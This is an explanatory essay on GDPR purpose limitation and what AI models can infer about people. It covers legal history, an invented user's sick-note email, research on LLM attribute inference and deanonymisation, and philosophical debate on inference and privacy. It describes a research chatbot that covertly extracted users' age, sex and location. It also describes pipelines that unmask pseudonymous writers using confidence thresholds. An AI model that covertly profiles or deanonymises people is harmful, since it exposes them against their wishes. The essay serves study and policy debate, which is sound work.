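# Purpose limitation and what AI models may infer about people

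## What is purpose limitation, and what does it mean to infer something about a person?

Purpose limitation is a rule of data protection law that bars an organisation from using personal data in ways incompatible with the stated purpose for which it collected them. For example, a clinic that takes a patient's phone number to confirm appointments may not pass it to a marketing firm. The best-known version is in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. AI models can now infer things about people that those people never disclosed. Whether the rule covers these inferences depends heavily on its wording, which its drafters focused on the moment of collection.

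Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR sets out purpose limitation. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's online law database, personal data must be "collected for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes". The controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to process the data, may not later process them "in a manner that is incompatible with those purposes". The GDPR defines "processing" very broadly, to include recording, storing, consulting, combining, disclosing and even erasing data.

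The fullest official commentary is still *Opinion 03/2013 on purpose limitation* (2013), by the Article 29 Working Party, an independent EU advisory body. It concerns the 1995 directive that the GDPR replaced, but the GDPR kept the directive's purpose clause almost unchanged. The Working Party considers a purpose specified if it has enough detail for an outsider to tell which processing it covers. "Improving users' experience" and "future research" are usually too vague. A purpose is explicit if, by the time of collection, the controller has expressed it clearly enough for regulators and the people concerned to understand it as the controller does. A purpose is legitimate if it is lawful in a broad sense, including under employment and consumer law. If a privacy notice is misleading, regulators can reconstruct the real purpose from the facts and from what people could reasonably expect.

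Two further points in the opinion matter for inference. Everything done to data after collection counts as "further processing", starting with storage, even when it serves the original purpose. And the legislators banned only incompatible uses, so later uses don't have to match the original one. An online grocer that delivers a weekly vegetable box uses the customer's address and bank details again every week, and the Article 29 Working Party saw no need to analyse whether that was compatible, but harder cases need a test.

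### The compatibility test

Article 6(4) of the GDPR sets out a compatibility test for controllers who want to use data for a new purpose without the person's consent or a specific law that allows it. For example, a grocer that wanted to search its customers' orders for signs of medical diets and sell the results to a health insurer would have to consider five factors.

- Any link between the old purpose and the new one. Delivering vegetables is close to planning next week's stock and a long way from pricing insurance.
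- The context of collection, especially the relationship between the person and the controller. Recital 50, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, adds the person's reasonable expectations. Customers expect a grocer to remember their address. They do not expect it to report on their diet.
- The nature of the data, in particular whether they are special category data (health, ethnicity, religion, politics, sexual orientation and similar matters) or concern criminal convictions. A street address is neither, but a run of low-potassium orders starts to look like health data.
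- The possible consequences for the person, here a higher premium or a refused policy.
- The existence of safeguards such as encryption or pseudonymisation, which means replacing names with codes and keeping the key elsewhere. This would do a lot for stock planning and very little against an insurer that wants to know about named customers.

The five factors closely follow a list that the Working Party had urged legislators to adopt, after finding that member states were applying quite different tests. The factors are not weighted, and the list is open-ended. The controller also applies the test to its own plans, so a regulator or court may not see the result until much later.

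The GDPR treats archiving in the public interest, scientific or historical research, and statistics as compatible purposes without a further test, provided that safeguards are in place. Under Recital 162, statistical results must be aggregate and must not support decisions about any particular person. The finding that vegetarians buy more lentils can therefore be a statistic, but the inference that a particular customer is a vegetarian cannot.

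Some of these rules may change. On 21 October 2026, member states agreed a position on simplifying the EU's data rules, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the position keeps the GDPR's definition of personal data and now goes into negotiations on the final law. Earlier in the year, the Council presidency had proposed stating explicitly that reuse for scientific research needs no extra compatibility test. The privacy group noyb objects in *AI* (2026) to another clause, which it says would presume that companies processing personal data "in the context of AI" have a legitimate interest in doing so.

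### Where the rule came from

Purpose limitation is more than forty years older than the GDPR. In 1973 an advisory committee to the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, led by the computer scientist Willis Ware, published *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*. The committee concluded that computers were making it much easier for record systems to affect people than for people to affect record systems. The third of its five proposed principles is an early and rather strict form of purpose limitation, under which individuals must be able to stop an organisation from using information obtained for one purpose for another without their consent. The committee also considered a public fear that somebody would use Social Security numbers to build dossiers out of scattered fragments, which it thought was harder to do than most laymen realised.

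In 1980 the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted guidelines that loosened the principle and required controllers to specify their purposes "not later than at the time of data collection", a phrase that OECD (2013) kept in the revised edition. Controllers may later add purposes that are "not incompatible" with the first, as long as they specify each change. The HEW committee had made consent central, but the guidelines made it one of two exceptions to the limit, along with legal authority. In 1981 the Council of Europe opened Convention 108 for signature, a treaty that also forbade incompatible use, and the 1995 EU directive added that purposes must be explicit.

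Germany reached the rule by a different argument, and it is the one that bears most directly on inference. The federal government had planned a census for 1983. Under the census law, officials could also use the answers to correct local population registers and could pass them on to other authorities. On 15 December 1983 the Federal Constitutional Court struck those provisions down and recognised a right to "informational self-determination", a person's power to decide in principle on the disclosure and use of their own data. The judges reasoned that the sensitivity of a piece of data does not depend only on what kind of data it is. It depends on what someone can do with it, and on what they can link it to. An item that looks trivial alone can take on new meaning in combination, and so under automatic processing there are no trivial data any more. The judges' answer was to require lawmakers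 to define the purpose of compulsory collection precisely and to tie later use to that purpose. (The same court returned to the rule in 2023, in a case about automated analysis of police data.)

So the judges of 1983 already had something like inference in view, and they dealt with it by controlling what data went in. Pohle (2015), in *Zweckbindung revisited*, a short history of the German rule, argues that lawyers knew from the start that computers have no purposes of their own and will process anything for any end, and deliberately imposed purposes on them. If Pohle is right, the general-purpose nature of modern systems is no objection to the rule, because the rule was a response to that property. The practical complaint is harder to dismiss. Von Grafenstein (2018), in *The Principle of Purpose Limitation in Data Protection Laws*, drew on a legal clinic that had advised more than a hundred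 startups, and found founders who could not reliably predict the next month of their business, let alone list their future purposes for data. Von Grafenstein still supported the rule, and thought that combining it with standards drawn up jointly by industry and regulators could even help innovation.

### Alice's email

Alice, an invented user, opens a general-purpose AI assistant early one morning and asks it for a short email to her manager, Dan. She tells it that she is off sick and will miss the seven o'clock handover on the ward. She wants the email to sound formal and to leave out what is wrong with her, because Dan asked a lot of questions the last two times. The assistant drafts three polite sentences, and Alice sends them.

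Her message contains given data, which she chose to state: she is ill today, her manager is called Dan, and there is a handover. The service will also hold observed data, which it records from her behaviour, such as the time of the request, the type of phone and the rough location of the connection. Inferred data are recorded conclusions about things she neither stated nor showed. A model could conclude from this message that Alice is probably a nurse, that she is wary of her manager, and that her illness keeps coming back and may be chronic.

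Each of these conclusions combines information about Alice with general knowledge, such as that people who attend early handovers on wards are often nurses. The word "handover" is a proxy here, a harmless-looking detail that correlates with something more revealing. The conclusions can be wrong because the general knowledge holds only for most people. Alice might be a ward clerk, or she might have had two colds.

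It is easy to confuse an inference with two other ways an AI system may hold facts about someone. First, a language model can sometimes reproduce parts of the enormous collections of writing it was trained on. If a local newspaper once named Alice as nurse of the year and a model repeats this, it has recalled a fact that somebody published and somebody else collected. Second, the provider may store chats. If it keeps Alice's message, it is holding given data, and whoever opens the file reads her own words.

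The differences show up when someone tries to remove the fact. Taking the newspaper article out of the training text would not stop a model from associating "ward" with nurses. Deleting the chat would not delete a note saying "recurring illness" that the system had already written somewhere else. In practice the three mix, since a model can draw new inferences from an old stored chat or fill a gap in an inference with something it memorised. A rough way to separate them is to ask whether anyone had recorded the fact about Alice before the model produced it.

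### Four stages

An inference about Alice can go through up to four stages, and a rule could apply at any of them.

Drawing the inference comes first. The assistant may register that Alice is wary of Dan simply to get the tone right, which is more or less what she asked for, and the only trace may be a slightly stiffer opening line. Storing the inference is a further step. An assistant that keeps notes on its users between conversations might record that Alice is a nurse with a recurring health problem. It may use that note weeks later, when Alice wants help applying for a more senior post, and steer her towards something less demanding. The provider might also pass the note on to an advertiser, or to the hospital if the hospital supplies the assistant to its staff, and Dan might then read it.

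An inference need not go through all four stages. The assistant draws and uses the inference about tone within seconds and perhaps never stores it, while a provider could pass on a note that it had never used itself. The GDPR's definition of processing lists recording, storage, use and disclosure, which cover three of the stages well, but it does not name drawing an inference. The closest term is "profiling", the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, in particular to analyse or predict such things as their health, behaviour or performance at work. A system that scores employees for sickness risk is plainly profiling them, but it is much less clear whether an assistant is doing so when it chooses a formal greeting.

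### A rule that starts at collection

The provider collected Alice's message to draft an email. If everything after collection is further processing, as the Article 29 Working Party held, then drawing conclusions from the message, such as the note about her health, is further processing, and the compatibility test applies. Judging Dan's likely reaction fits the purpose of drafting the email, but telling an advertiser about a chronic illness does not.

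But the illness was not in the message. Nobody collected it, so it has no purpose set at collection, which is where the law usually starts. One could treat the note as new personal data with a purpose of its own. The controller might then name that purpose when it makes the inference, without involving Alice, and the rule would hold it only to a commitment it had made to itself. Alternatively, the note could inherit the purpose of the message it came from. That protects Alice better, but only for as long as somebody can trace the note back to the message, and an inference may rest on fifty messages with several different purposes. The third factor of the compatibility test, "the nature of the personal data", raises the same problem, because a controller could assess either the bland request for an email or the health condition inferred from it, and would get very different answers. EU judges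 have gone some way towards the second view by treating data that indirectly reveal a sensitive fact as sensitive themselves.

Specifying the purpose in advance is no easier. CNIL, the French data protection authority, accepts that the developer of a general-purpose model cannot foresee every application, and asks instead for the type of system and the capabilities the developer can reasonably foresee. Its examples of a sufficiently specified purpose include a large language model that can write emails, translate, summarise and perform "analysis of feelings", and a voice recognition model that identifies a speaker's age and gender. Purpose limitation therefore does not forbid inference as such, and inferring things about people can be the declared purpose. CNIL does expect whoever deploys a model to define the purpose of that deployment as precisely as possible. This is manageable for a system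 that counts passengers on a station platform. But the provider of Alice's assistant, which offers help with whatever its users bring, could not have listed in advance everything a model might conclude from a sick nurse's request for three polite sentences.

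## What can current models infer about a person, and how reliably?

Researchers were predicting people's undisclosed characteristics from their online behaviour long before chatbots. In 2013 Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel studied the Likes of more than 58,000 Facebook users, which showed the photos, books, sports and websites they had clicked to approve. *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability* reports that the researchers recorded whether each user had Liked each of about 55,000 items, compressed this table to 100 components, and used those to predict each user's characteristics. *Toward Psychoinformatics* reports that the researchers could tell users apart by sexuality, ethnicity or political attitudes in more than 80% of cases.

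Personality was harder to predict. Correlations between the estimates and users' scores on a standard questionnaire ranged from 0.29 to 0.43, where 1 would be a perfect match. Azucar and colleagues later pooled many studies of social media traces and, according to *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits*, found correlations from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion. At 0.40, the estimates account for 16% of the variation in questionnaire scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 63 of every 100 people the model rates as more extraverted than average score above average on the questionnaire, compared with 50 by chance. That may be useful to an advertiser with a million users, but it is little help to a manager who wants to know whether a particular nurse is outgoing. People may reveal more in months of private chats with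 an assistant, but these studies covered only social media.

Such methods needed a large group of users who had already disclosed the characteristic, so that a model could learn which Likes went with it. Large language models need no such training. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave nine of these models the comments that 520 Reddit users had posted between 2012 and early 2016, and asked for eight attributes: age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income. The researchers had no record of the users' real details, so they spent about 112 hours reading the comments and labelling the attributes themselves, and kept the 1,066 labels of which they were at least quite certain. GPT-4, the best model, matched 85.5% of these with its first guess and 95.2% with one of its first three. It did best on sex (97.8%) and worst on income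 (62.5%), for which there were only 40 labels.

*Beyond Memorization* gives an example, modelled on real comments, of a user who complains about a nasty intersection where they always get stuck "waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4 placed the writer in Melbourne, where drivers make that turn. A person who knew Melbourne, or who looked the phrase up, could have done the same. The main difference was that the models cost about a hundredth as much as the human readers and took about a 240th of the time.

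The answer key came from people reading the same comments, so the 85.5% figure measures agreement with careful readers. A model that repeated a reader's mistake was marked correct. The humans had one advantage in the comparison, because they could see which forum a comment came from and could search the web for the hardest cases.

### Newer models

Among the models that Staab and colleagues tested, larger ones made more accurate inferences. Llama 2 got 51% right with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and 66% with 70 billion. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) reports a similar pattern for later open models, but only within a model family. Gemma-4-12B did better than the larger Qwen3-14B, and Llama-2-13B did worse than several smaller models, so size alone is a poor guide to what a model can infer.

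A model can infer facts about a person without a long history. In *Improving User Privacy in Personalized Generation* (2026), a model answered multiple-choice questions about chatbot users and could get 55% right from the user's query alone. Multiple-choice questions are easier than open ones, although the researchers made these harder by choosing similar options. Staab and colleagues simulated a chatbot that chatted pleasantly while secretly trying to learn the user's age, sex and home. The users were also models, instructed not to reveal these things, and the chatbot guessed right 59% of the time over 224 conversations.

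*Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested whether current models could name the writer of a single text, without web access, a list of candidates or other writing samples. The texts included 15,136 peer reviews for ICML 2020, a machine learning conference. Neither the reviews nor their authorship had ever been public, so no model could have memorised the answers. These are the shares of reviews for which each model named the right reviewer.

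| Model | Developer | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 55.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 48.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 37.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 22.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 5.4% |

Fable 5.2 came out less than two months after Opus 5.5. The gap between them was wider on Reddit comments, where Fable 5.2 gave the right username for 31% and Opus 5.5 for 17%. When Desai and colleagues let Fable 5.2 choose from the conference's public list of reviewers, its score on a sample of 2,000 reviews rose from 55% to 76%. The highest possible score was 84%, because some reviewers had kept their names off the list. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026), human researchers who made a few guesses at who had written an anonymised paper got 11% right, and language models doing the same got 42%.

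How often a model can identify a writer from their text depends heavily on who the writer is. Fable 5.2 identified 69% of comments by Reddit users with more than 500 posts in the forum over the past year, 13% for users with one to 50 posts, and 2% for inactive users. It named the author of every short story whose writer had more than 10,000 ratings on Goodreads, a book review site, but of only 4% of stories by writers without a profile there. The model was probably trained on a lot of the writing of the people it identifies, and recognises their style and subjects. This blurs the line between recalling a fact and inferring one. Nobody had published who wrote which review, so each answer is an inference, but it is based on what the model memorised about the reviewer.

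The sick nurse in the previous section has presumably published little, so she or he would be safe from this test for now. But for Reddit accounts that Fable 5.2 rated as only a little familiar, accuracy rose from 8% to 38% when the researchers let it reason at greater length. The model's confidence was also a good guide to which answers to trust. On the recent public texts, its answers were right 87% of the time when it put its confidence at 25% or more, so anyone using it to unmask people could keep those answers and discard the rest.

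### Adding up fragments

A model that does not recognise a writer's style can still collect details about the writer and look for someone who matches. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed the links and other direct identifiers, then gave a summary of each user's posts to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent identified 226 users correctly and named the wrong person for 25, at a cost of $1 to $4 per user. Lermen and colleagues think most pseudonymous accounts would be harder to identify, since people who link to their LinkedIn profiles are not really trying to stay anonymous.

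Lermen and colleagues then built a larger-scale version with four steps. A language model reads someone's posts and extracts details such as job, city and hobbies. A search compares these details with a pool of other profiles and returns the closest. A stronger model picks the likeliest match, or none. Finally, a confidence score lets the attacker discard doubtful matches. They used this to look for the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. With the threshold set so that 99% of the matches were correct, it still found 45% of the people. A classical technique, adapted from an attack on Netflix's anonymised film ratings, found 0.1%. However, every person they searched for had an account in the pool, which a real attacker could not count on.

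The same researchers tested whether a person's accounts become easier to link as small details accumulate. They took 9,781 Reddit users who discussed films in both a general forum and specialist ones, and treated each user's two sets of posts as separate accounts. The method linked the two sets for 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both places, and for 48.1% of those with ten or more films in common. In both cases, nine in ten of the links it proposed were right. The German constitutional judges argued in 1983 that trivial data take on new meaning in combination, and a single film mention is trivial data. Both sets of posts came from one person using one account, so they probably resemble each other more than a real person's public and secret accounts would.

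Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) revisited the Netflix problem in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*. With the fewest clues per person, AI agents recovered 79.2% of identities, compared with 56.0% for a classical matching method. In other experiments, agents sometimes linked records to individuals without being asked to identify anyone. An organisation could therefore end up holding an identification it never set out to make, which matters for purpose limitation.

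In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an agent that starts from someone's name and employer or university and assembles a profile from public sources. Each profile took under ten minutes and cost less than $3, and over 90% of the facts were accurate. The paper also describes how scattered posts can reveal a name. A student posts an acceptance email from a security conference with the name blacked out and says it is their first paper. In another post, the student praises the food near campus, and the platform displays the city. The city has only one university, and the conference publishes its list of papers and authors.

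An AI provider may hold far more information about a user than this. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) tested whether a provider could identify who wrote anonymised prompts, and found that rewriting the prompts beforehand barely changed the success rate.

### Photographs

Models can also infer where someone took a photograph from clues such as vegetation, road markings and architecture. Their accuracy is harder to measure than it looks. In *Where or Who?*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) audited five standard tests, which score a system on photos whose location is known. In four of them, 56% to 98% of the test photos came from photographers whose other photos were in the reference collections that specialised systems learn from or search. People tend to photograph the same places with the same camera, so a system could find the location by matching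 the photographer.

Jiang and colleagues rebuilt two of the tests so that no photographer's work appeared in both the reference photos and the test photos. On street-level photos, the share for which a specialised system called PLONK named the right country fell from 73% to 47%. The drop did not simply come from having fewer photos, since removing the same number at random changed the results of the systems they retrained or re-indexed by little more than one percentage point. Two general-purpose models that use no reference photos, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, moved up to first and second place on both tests. The overlap in photographers had therefore made specialised tools look like the bigger threat to privacy, when the general-purpose models were better on photos by an unfamiliar photographer.

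### How to read an accuracy figure

An accuracy figure means little without the base rate, which is how common the characteristic is. Suppose 5% of users have a chronic illness, and a model that looks for signs of it in their messages is right 90% of the time, both for people who have the illness and for people who don't. Among 1,000 users, the model flags 45 of the 50 who are ill and 95 of the 950 who are not. Only 45 of the 140 people it flags, or about a third, are ill. A program that never flagged anyone would be more accurate than the model, because it would be right 95% of the time. In general, if *b* is the base rate, *h* the share of people with the characteristic whom a model flags, and *f* the share of people without it whom the model flags, the chance that a flagged person has the characteristic is *hb* / (*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

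Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, found something similar in published research. They studied attacks in which somebody has an incomplete record about a person and queries a model trained on the full records to fill the gap. Survey statisticians have filled gaps without such a model for decades, using imputation, which picks the missing value *t* with the highest probability given the known fields *v*, written Pr(*t* | *v*). If somebody's age, job and district are on file, imputation supplies the most likely income for people like that.

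Jayaraman and Evans tested several attacks that tried to infer a person's sex, or their race or ethnicity, from models trained on US census data and Texas hospital records. Always guessing the most common value beat three of the attacks in three of the four settings, and was right 78% of the time for race in the census data. The one attack that consistently did better included imputation (estimating missing values from other data), and it did about as well as imputation alone. Most of the attacks therefore revealed what was typical of a population, and very little about the individual whose record had helped to train the model.

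They also thought average accuracy was the wrong measure, since people with a rarer characteristic usually have the most to lose. So they looked at the 100 hospital patients who seemed most likely to be Hispanic, in data where about 28% of patients were Hispanic, and counted how many an attacker got right. With 5,000 other records from the same population, the attacker correctly identified about 62 by imputation and about 64 by examining the model's inner workings. With only 50 other records, the attacker correctly identified 24 by imputation, slightly worse than picking at random, and 50 by examining the model. A trained model helps most when the attacker knows little about the population, because the model already contains information about it.

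Jayaraman and Evans argue that an inference that only imputes can still be harmful. I think they are right, since a guess based on what is typical can be correct and do damage. Such guesses are also a problem for purpose limitation, because the knowledge behind them comes from other people's data, and limits on the use of one person's records would leave most of it in place.

A good study therefore reports how much the personal data improve on an informed guess. *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles* (Matz, Menges and colleagues, 2019) did this for 2,623 Americans. Likes and status updates predicted income with a correlation of up to 0.43, and they explained a further 6 to 16% of the variation in income on top of a range of socio-demographic facts. By the same standard, the 97.8% accuracy on sex in the 2023 Reddit results is less impressive than it sounds, because always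 naming the more common sex would be right at least half the time. The 86.2% on location is better evidence that GPT-4 was picking up clues in the comments, because location was a free-text answer and so harder to guess.

Results also depend on whether the people in a test resemble ordinary people. Staab and colleagues took their comments from 381 forums where they thought users were likely to reveal personal attributes, so the same models would presumably learn less from a random handful of comments. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) gives an idea of how large the difference can be. Wen and Li used a model to help write 822 synthetic interviews about using AI at work, each based on the public web pages of a real person who had once answered strangers' questions on Reddit. The strongest of the AI agents they tested, which could search the web, named the right person in 47 to 48% of the interviews.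 The interviews were realistic enough that human judges could not tell them from real ones.

Wen and Li also tried to identify the speakers in 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had published in anonymised form. They could verify 43 matches, or 3.4%. The speakers' true identities aren't available to check against, so the real figure may be higher, but it is unlikely to be close to the 47% for the synthetic interviews. Those were about people with a public web presence, while the real ones were about whoever had agreed to take part. I would use 47% as a guide to the risk for people who promote their work online and 3.4% for most others.

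### Whether the label measures what it names

The inferences discussed so far, such as a person's name, country or income, have factual answers. It is less clear what a correct answer would be for labels such as "emotion", "trustworthiness" or "political orientation". For example, a model trained on strangers' ratings of how trustworthy a face looks may predict the ratings very well and still be no help in predicting who keeps their promises. Psychologists call this a question of validity, meaning whether a measurement captures the thing it is named after.

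In *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025) challenge the idea that AI can infer "everything from everything" and that the law should therefore stop distinguishing sensitive data from other data. They argue that many of the famous demonstrations of AI inference rest on "conceptual overfitting", in which developers force a complicated concept to fit whatever data are easy to get, even if the data have little to do with it.

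They find this at each stage of building a model. Developers tend to start with the data they already have rather than the data best suited to the question. A typical project collects everything available about social media users who state their politics, trains a model to find patterns, and then applies it to users who don't. Developers also need examples labelled with the right answers. One well-known study paid online workers to fill in a depression questionnaire and then linked their scores to the colours in their Instagram photos. A clinician would combine such a questionnaire with interviews, medical history and physical examinations. In another study, a model used a phone's motion sensor to infer how somebody was moving and then inferred their emotions from the movement, so errors in the first step carried over into the second.

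Testing does not catch these problems, because a model that reproduces a poor label accurately gets a high score. Engelmann and Nissenbaum add that nobody, themselves included, can say how high a score would be enough. They give the example of a model that distinguishes Democrats from Republicans from their faces with 72% accuracy.

The argument is convincing about depression and emotion, but it is much weaker against the strongest results above. When Fable 5.2 names a reviewer, the name is either right or wrong, and judging it doesn't depend on a questionnaire. The purpose of the inference also matters. Engelmann and Nissenbaum mention that American insurers often use credit scores to set premiums. For that, an insurer needs only a correlation with claims, not a theory of why careful borrowers drive carefully. Poor validity also doesn't protect the person concerned. If an employer's system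 records a nurse as "probably depressed" based on her photos, the record may affect her shifts whether or not it measures depression.

Engelmann and Nissenbaum accept much of this. They conclude that AI inferences, even if they fall well short of "everything from everything", still undermine rules that depend mainly on the category of the data, because a model can infer protected data from unprotected data. One such rule is the GDPR's stricter treatment of special category data. Lawmakers could move more kinds of data into the protected categories, as happened with Social Security numbers in the United States, but Engelmann and Nissenbaum expect this to work only until models improve. They would keep the categories and add rules about who may receive information, in what role and on what conditions.

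## Can an inference wrong someone who disclosed the premises willingly?

A model can infer from Alice's email that she has a recurring illness without anyone opening her medical file. She wrote the message herself and sent it to a service she had chosen. Philosophers disagree about whether she has any moral complaint, and they mostly treat this as a question of the right to privacy and what it takes to give that right up. If Alice gave up her privacy over the illness by sending the message, a legal rule against the inference needs a justification other than her privacy.

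The usual starting point is *The Right to Privacy*, a 1975 paper by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. Thomson imagined someone who owns a picture and has a right that others not look at it. She thought the owner waives that right by inviting people to look, or by absent-mindedly leaving the picture where a visitor could hardly avoid seeing it. She did not discuss inferences, but the same reasoning seems to cover whatever a visitor could work out from the picture.

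### The Inference Principle

Mainz (2022), in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, defends the Inference Principle, which holds that anyone who has obtained information legitimately may infer whatever they like from it without violating anybody's right to privacy. In Mainz's main example, Smith tells his friend Tom, a doctor, that he is on dialysis at home. Tom knows that people on dialysis have failing kidneys. Smith doesn't know this, and would rather Tom didn't find out about his kidneys. Mainz argues that Tom does nothing wrong by inferring that Smith's kidneys are failing.

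1. Tom learned about the dialysis legitimately, because Smith chose to tell him.
2. Tom learned the medical fact legitimately, from a textbook.
3. Drawing a correct conclusion from two facts is not a wrong in itself.
4. Unobjectionable steps from an unobjectionable starting point lead to an unobjectionable result.
5. So Tom does not violate Smith's right to privacy by concluding that his kidneys are failing.

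The fourth premise is modelled on Robert Nozick's theory of justice, in which a distribution of goods is just if it arose through just steps from a just starting point. Many people reject that theory because it permits great inequality. Mainz replies that people don't usually find it unjust when one person knows a lot about somebody and another knows nothing.

Most of the dispute is about the third premise, since anyone who thinks that inferring a secret is a way of taking it will reject that premise. Mainz defends it by arguing that otherwise merely having a thought could violate someone's rights. Most theorists deny that even racist thoughts do this, and object to the conduct that follows from them. Thomson had similarly argued that you can violate a man's right to privacy by looking at him or listening to him, but never "by simply knowing something about him".

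Mainz applies the principle to machine learning too. In one example, Jones likes telling his neighbour Tim technical details about his pickup truck. Tim, a data scientist, trains a model on public data and finds that owners of that type of truck very probably vote Republican. Mainz thinks it is permissible for Tim to run the model on Jones, even though Jones hides his politics.

The principle applies only to correct inferences from legitimately obtained information, and Mainz is willing to grant that companies obtained much of their data illegitimately. A footnote considers a case where Tom asks about the dialysis because he knows what he can infer from the answer, and also knows that Smith is unaware of this and would object. Mainz suggests that Tom may then have obtained the information by deception, in which case the principle would not apply.

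### Waiver and intention

In 2014 Samaritans, a British and Irish suicide-prevention charity, launched a web app called Radar that scanned public tweets for signs of distress. Anyone who signed up got an alert when a person they followed on Twitter seemed to be struggling. Samaritans did not notify the people whose tweets the app scanned, and said that privacy was "not an issue" because the tweets were public. Members of the public started a petition against it within days, and the charity withdrew Radar nine days after the launch.

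Rumbold and Wilson (2018) argue in *Privacy Rights and Public Information* that the charity was wrong about what people give up when they post something.

1. People have a right to a reasonable measure of control over how they present themselves to others. (Rumbold and Wilson take this from the philosopher Andrei Marmor, but think their case works with other accounts of privacy.)
2. Waiving a right takes an intentional act. You do not give away your car by leaving the keys in it.
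3. People can intend to publish one fact without intending to publish everything that follows from it.
4. So they can keep a right over the inferred fact, and someone who works it out, with good reason to think they wanted it private, infringes that right.

Rumbold and Wilson's main example is Annabel, a famous actress who posts her DNA online under her own name to promote genetic research. She has a rare genetic disorder that she keeps secret, and she does not realise that an expert can detect it in the data. Brian, a researcher, finds it and tells the newspapers. Most readers will think that Brian wrongs her, but surely much of that reaction is to his telling the newspapers. The second example leaves the newspapers out. Annabel chats to Sherlock Holmes at a party, and he deduces the disorder from her stories. Rumbold and Wilson accept that Holmes infringes her right if he makes any effort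 to work it out, even if he tells no one, and they admit that this is surprising.

They soften the result in three ways. If you can't help drawing a conclusion, your duty not to draw it becomes "defunct", but you still have a duty not to spread it. For example, one taste of a friend's coq au vin may be enough to tell you that he did not spend the summer training as a chef. The right also covers only facts about people's lives, not other people's judgments of their character. Finally, infringing the right may be justified overall, for example if you tell the family that your sister has lost her job so that they can support her.

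Mainz answers that people can waive rights by accident. On some accounts, consent is an act of communication, so it depends on what you conveyed, even if you meant something else. Mainz also argues that Rumbold and Wilson's view has an odd consequence. Suppose Tim knows about the link between trucks and votes before Jones moves in, and knows he won't be able to stop himself applying it. On their view, Tim should look away when Jones drives home and cover his ears when Jones talks about the truck. Someone who hadn't yet learned to reason from the evidence would even have some duty to avoid a logic course.

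This is a good objection to a strict duty between neighbours, but it is much weaker when applied to companies, because a company can respect people's secrets simply by not building the model.

In *Privacy Rights Forfeiture*, Hanin (2022) takes a position between the two. People can unintentionally lose a right to privacy through carelessness if they ignored a predictable risk, failed to take reasonable precautions, and would now unfairly burden others by insisting on it. A couple who shout at each other beside an open window have forfeited their privacy against passers-by. Annabel has probably forfeited hers too, because the risk of posting DNA is obvious. But Hanin believes that disclosing a fact does not forfeit privacy over everything others can infer from it, especially when the inference is sensitive and hard to predict.

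Predictability seems like the correct test, but as people learn what models can do, more inferences become predictable, and the right could shrink. Mainz remarks that many people already know that companies draw inferences from what they share online. Hanin limits the problem by asking what else the person could have done. A household with only one electricity supplier keeps its right over its usage data even if the supplier openly sells the data to marketers, but a household that could have chosen an otherwise identical supplier that doesn't sell data may lose the right.

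### The detective, the friend and the firm

The three positions lead to different verdicts in particular cases, the first of which is Holmes at the party. Mainz would say that Holmes did not wrong Annabel, provided he didn't coax the stories out of her to get at her secret. Rumbold and Wilson would say that he did, unless he had a good enough reason. Hanin thinks a duty not to think certain thoughts "goes too far", but would presumably want Holmes to keep the secret to himself, since a guest can hardly guard against inferences as skilled as his.

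In the second case, Maya, an invented guest at a dinner, turns down wine and leaves the table twice, and a friend guesses that she is pregnant. Even Rumbold and Wilson would find no fault with the guess itself, because it was involuntary. They would object if the friend then went through Maya's bag for vitamins, and so would Mainz, because that is an illegitimate way of obtaining information. If the friend only went over Maya's behaviour in her head, Rumbold and Wilson would object but Mainz would not. On Hanin's account, Maya has not forfeited anything, because she could hardly avoid all dinners for months.

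The third case is a supermarket chain that estimates, from loyalty-card records, which of its millions of customers are pregnant. Rumbold and Wilson's excuse for the friend, that the inference was involuntary, doesn't apply here because the chain chose to search for pregnancies. The chain also has good reason to think that many customers want to keep the news to themselves. Hanin's answer would depend on whether shoppers could have foreseen the inference and had somewhere else to shop.

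Mainz denies that scale makes a principled difference. In one example, Facebook infers the politics of somebody who has no account from the politics of their friends. Mainz points out that people draw such conclusions about their friends' friends all the time, sometimes correctly, and that nobody calls this a violation. But the supermarket differs from these people in more than scale, because it set out to look for pregnancies, records the results, and does this to people it has never met.

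A defender of the supermarket could add that it learns only that a particular customer is probably pregnant. Munch (2021), in *Don't Look*, a dissertation on the morality of privacy, argues that this should not settle the matter. A statistical inference has the form "most Fs are Gs, this is an F, so this is probably a G". It may never justify full belief, but it can justify a credence, or degree of confidence. Munch considers ordinary privacy violations, such as X-raying somebody's safe, and finds that the leading explanations of why they are wrong also apply to some statistical inferences. If X-raying the safe is wrong because someone might abuse what they find, a confident estimate of the contents carries the same risk. Mainz declines to answer this in full, but suggests that people object to the X-ray and accept the statistics because only the X-ray is an illegitimate way of getting the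 premises.

### Four things that might be wrong

Part of the disagreement comes from treating an inference as one act, when somebody might object to at least four things in these cases.

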